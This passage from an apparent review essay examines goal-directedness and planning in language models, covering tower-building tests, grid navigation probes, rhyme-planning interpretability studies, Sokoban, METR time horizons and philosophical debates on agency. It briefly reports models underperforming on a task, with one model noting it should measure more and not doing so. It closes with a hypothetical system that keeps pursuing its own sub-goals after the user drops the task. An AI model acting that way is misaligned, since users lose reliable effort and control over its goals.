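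With four blocks, a random pair makes a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest blocks make one of 17. Suppose a model measures well enough to reach 16.8 centimetres on average but reaches only 16.2. Its goal-directedness is then 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67.

Everitt and colleagues estimate what a model could achieve by testing each ability separately. In one task, they ask the model only to find the height of one block. They record its errors and simulate the towers it would build if it measured just as well during the larger task. In another task, the model divides the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, it builds those towers while one action in five goes wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt. In a fourth, it does all of this without being told the heights.

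Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified set of towers, but no better than the others when it also had to choose which towers to build. The models came in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the metric captures something stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

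Most of the eight models tested were not fully goal-directed, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came so close that the difference may have been due to chance. Developers have since replaced all eight, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. Telling strong models apart would require harder tasks.

A low score may also mean that a model is pursuing a different goal. Everitt and colleagues measure only directedness towards the goal in the prompt, and they point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or finish promptly. A model that skips measurements may be pursuing one of those aims efficiently. The same problem arose with *E. coli* swimming towards a chemical it cannot digest.

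### A map and a key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested both a model's behaviour and its internal workings. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to move to a goal square, one step at a time. On 7 by 7 grids, 97% of its moves lay on a shortest path, compared with 79% on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not just favouring certain directions.

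In some grids, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it succeeded every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. This resembles the rat that presses a lever for food it no longer wants, except that the model had not learned the habit in this maze. Arghal and colleagues suggest that this happens because keys in the training text usually help people make progress in games.

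To look for a map of the grid inside the network, Arghal and colleagues next trained a *probe*, a small separate network, to predict each square's contents from the model's internal activity. The probe was correct about 70% of the time. It located the model's own position and the goal to within two squares on average, but was imprecise about walls. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% were right on the map the probe recovered. They take this as a sign that many errors came from a faulty picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

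This would be a good way to tell a mistaken belief from a missing goal, but the evidence is weaker than the figure makes it seem. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves usually lead closer to the goal, so a move that is wrong on the real grid would often be right on an inaccurate map by chance. The real grid also accounted for the model's moves slightly better on average than the recovered map did.

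A second probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. Just before the model began its written reasoning, the probe got the first move right 42% of the time and all of the first five right 7% of the time, compared with 25% and 0.1% for random guessing. After the reasoning, it got the first move right 66% of the time but did worse than before on sequences of five or more. However, a probe could beat random guessing without finding any plan. If it detected only that the goal was to the lower right, it could guess a run of moves down and to the right.

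A stronger test is to change the internal activity and observe the effect. Arghal and colleagues copied in activity from a run in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. This had no effect when they replaced the activity in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had read the map. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either at the tokens that described the grid or just before the move. The network therefore contains information about the grid, but the researchers have not shown that it uses the map they found.

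### Why training on the next token settles little

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token of existing text. This training can reward the network for computing what is likely to come several tokens later, even though its score at each position depends only on the next token. The model is therefore not necessarily myopic. For example, after "She was good with numbers, so she became", the next word may be "a" or "an", depending on whether the writer has a banker or an accountant in mind. A network that works out the likely profession first will predict the article better.

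Developers now often train models further with reinforcement learning, rewarding a whole answer or a finished task. This lengthens the discount horizon, because an early token can get credit for a result hundreds of tokens later. A longer horizon does not establish lookahead, since the model-free mouse learned to take a long corridor without it.

Some researchers argue that such a network cannot plan at all. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, cite the claim by Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues that a system that spends constant time on every token cannot do principled reasoning by itself. A fixed amount of computation per token rules out a search of unlimited depth but allows a short one. A model can also write out intermediate steps and build on them, which gives it more computation for a harder problem.

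### Rhymes prepared in advance

Rhyming verse is a convenient test of planning because we know in advance that the rhyme will come at the end of the line. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the second line began, the researchers found activity corresponding to "rabbit" and "habit". This suggests that the model planned possible rhymes in advance, rather than improvising the line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word.

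When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" activity, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The middle of the line changed along with the ending, which suggests that the model had been choosing words to lead up to the rhyme. The researchers then inserted activity for another word, such as "green", in 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, the insertion worked only at the line break. They found planned words in about half the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some.

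Maar and colleagues divide this process into *forward planning*, which creates a representation of a later word, and *backward planning*, which uses that representation to choose the words in between. They looked for both in 23 openly available models. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged its internal activity at the end of many lines with each rhyme. They then added 1.5 times the difference between the two averages at a single position in a new poem. After a line ending in "wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards "-ight".

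In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. Maar and colleagues also removed the first line of each poem and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. It chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line must have contained some preparation for that rhyme. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal in such models and occurs even in small ones with a billion parameters.

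Ma and Rui reached a more cautious conclusion in *Where's the Plan?* (2026). They studied three model families at more than ten sizes and distinguished information that a probe can read from information that the network relies on. In all three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break, and more easily in larger models. But when they replaced the activity there, they found that only Gemma-3-27B depended on it.

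The two results may be compatible, because Maar and colleagues steered at whichever position worked best, which could be the last word of the first line. Steering there might only change which sound the model later retrieves for the rhyme. That would explain the new ending without any planning, but it would not so easily explain changes in the middle of the next line. Steering the same models at both positions and comparing the effects on the middle words could settle the question.

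*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning by two conditions. An internal representation must cause the model to produce a specific later word or concept, and it must also shape the preceding text so that the word or concept fits. In the Qwen-3 family, some models had a representation of an upcoming word like "accountant" that caused them to write "an" instead of "a". This ability grew with model size. In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

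The best of these cases qualify as planning, at least if choosing a word counts as an action. The model picks an ending and then chooses words that lead to it, much as backward induction starts from the goal. The lookahead is short, since "rabbit" is the seventh word of its line and an article comes one word before its noun. These experiments also examine only planning that the model does not write out. A model that writes out a thirty-step plan before starting a task may look much further ahead, but researchers would still have to check that its later actions depend on the plan.

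### Planning in a network that learned without a model

The clearest evidence of internal planning comes from a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game by a model-free method, without being given a model of the game or a procedure for searching ahead.

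Bush and colleagues used probes to find representations of the long-term effects of the network's actions, and traced how these developed into plans. When they altered the plans, the network's behaviour changed accordingly. The network also did better with extra computing time before it moved, and this ability appeared at the same stage of training as the plans. Its method resembled a search that works forward from the current position and backward from the goal, pursuing many lines at once.

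"Model-free" therefore describes how this network was trained rather than how it plays. Friston and colleagues' label "reactive" fits a learner that only looks up stored values, but the Sokoban network appears to work out consequences using a procedure it learned in training. Determining whether a system plans therefore requires examining the trained system, and its training method can at most suggest where to look.

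### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is easily confused with a planning horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same tasks. The time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds on half of its attempts.

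METR estimates a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. This is the latest estimate within the range METR can measure well. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, it gives only a lower bound of 16 hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

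The 12-hour figure does not measure how far ahead a model plans. A programmer can spend a day running a test, fixing the first error and running the test again, without thinking beyond the next error, and a model could complete the same job the same way. A hard chess problem may take a person only ten minutes but require searching many moves ahead.

Greater reliability alone can lengthen a model's time horizon. Suppose a task consists of ten-minute steps that must all succeed, and a model has a 99% chance of succeeding at each. It will complete a task of 69 steps half the time, which gives it a horizon of about 11.5 hours. If its failure rate per step drops from 1% to 0.5%, its horizon doubles to about 23 hours, even though it plans no further ahead than before.

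The time horizon differs from a discount horizon because it doesn't measure how much weight a system gives to later rewards. A system that gave weight only to rewards in the next minute could have a long time horizon if a person divided its work into suitable pieces.

The time horizon comes closest to measuring reach, because completing a long task means bringing about a result at the end of many actions. But it is based on how long the task takes a person. A model may finish in 40 minutes what takes a programmer 12 hours, so its result lies only 40 minutes in the future. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for "reliably". A rising time horizon shows that systems can keep a long series of actions on course, which matters for how much they can do unsupervised, but it doesn't show how they do it.

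### Four views of the same systems

In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024), Patrick Butlin argues that artificial systems that learn by reinforcement can meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. If they also use a model of their environment to search ahead, he thinks they may be capable of what could reasonably be called acting for reasons. By this standard, a language model that has only learned to predict text is a doubtful case, because it has not learned from the results of its own actions. A language model also trained by reinforcement on real tasks is a stronger candidate.

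In *Predictive Minds* (2023), Jan Kulveit, Clem von Stengel and Roman Leventov describe language models as atypical active inference agents. A language model has a generative model and produces outputs that affect the world, but at the time it lacked a tight loop between acting and perceiving the effects. If someone posts a model's answer online, it may reach the training data of a later model, but only after months and mixed with all the other data. Kulveit and colleagues expected the loop to close soon.

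In *Generating Meaning* (2024), Giovanni Pezzulo, Thomas Parr, Paul Cisek and colleagues use the same theory to emphasise how living things differ from generative AI. They argue that living things learn their models by acting, because they have to control what they sense to stay alive. Generative AI learns passively from data that others have collected. They consider testing a model by intervening in the world essential for genuine understanding.

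Enactivists deny that these systems are agents at all, with or without tools, because the systems do not produce their own norms.

Some of this disagreement is factual, and some of the facts have changed. A running system that edits a program, reads the error message and edits it again perceives the effects of its actions within seconds. Such systems now have the loop that Kulveit and colleagues found missing, although a chatbot without tools still lacks most of it. Some models also no longer learn only from what others have written, because they are trained with reinforcement learning on tasks. Whether passive learning leaves lasting gaps in understanding is another factual question. If Pezzulo and colleagues are right, models that have learned only from text should do noticeably worse at predicting the effects of interventions that the text never describes.

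Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed about the facts. Butlin could accept everything Friston and colleagues say about how a simple reinforcement learner works and still call it a minimal agent, where they would call it reactive. They differ over how strict the definition of "agent" should be. The enactive denial that current AI systems are agents is also a disagreement of this kind. However well a system planned, Nave could reply that nothing is at stake for it, because someone can stop the program, keep its files and start it again next year.

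One can dispute both the facts about current systems and the criterion for agency. Haidemariam (2026), in *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, claims that agentic AI represents, evaluates and revises its own goals. Haidemariam also calls such systems "autopoietic", a biological term for systems that produce themselves, but uses it to mean that they stay coherent as circumstances change. This does not answer the enactive objection, because the enactive tradition requires far more than coherence. A loop of planning, acting and evaluating does not rebuild the computer it runs on or the network it uses.

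The claim about goals is more substantial, and it conflicts with Chai and Railton's assessment. They say that people still set the goals of most AI systems, and that these systems are free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans. They add that having goals set by others is not part of the general idea of agency, since humans and other animals revise their final goals as well as their means of reaching them.

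An experimenter could test the claim with a kind of devaluation. Suppose a system working on a market report has set itself several sub-goals, such as collecting prices every morning. The user then says that nobody needs the report any more, without mentioning the sub-goals. If the system drops them all, it had only been revising its means. If it keeps collecting prices, it might have acquired a goal of its own or, like the rat at the lever, a habit.
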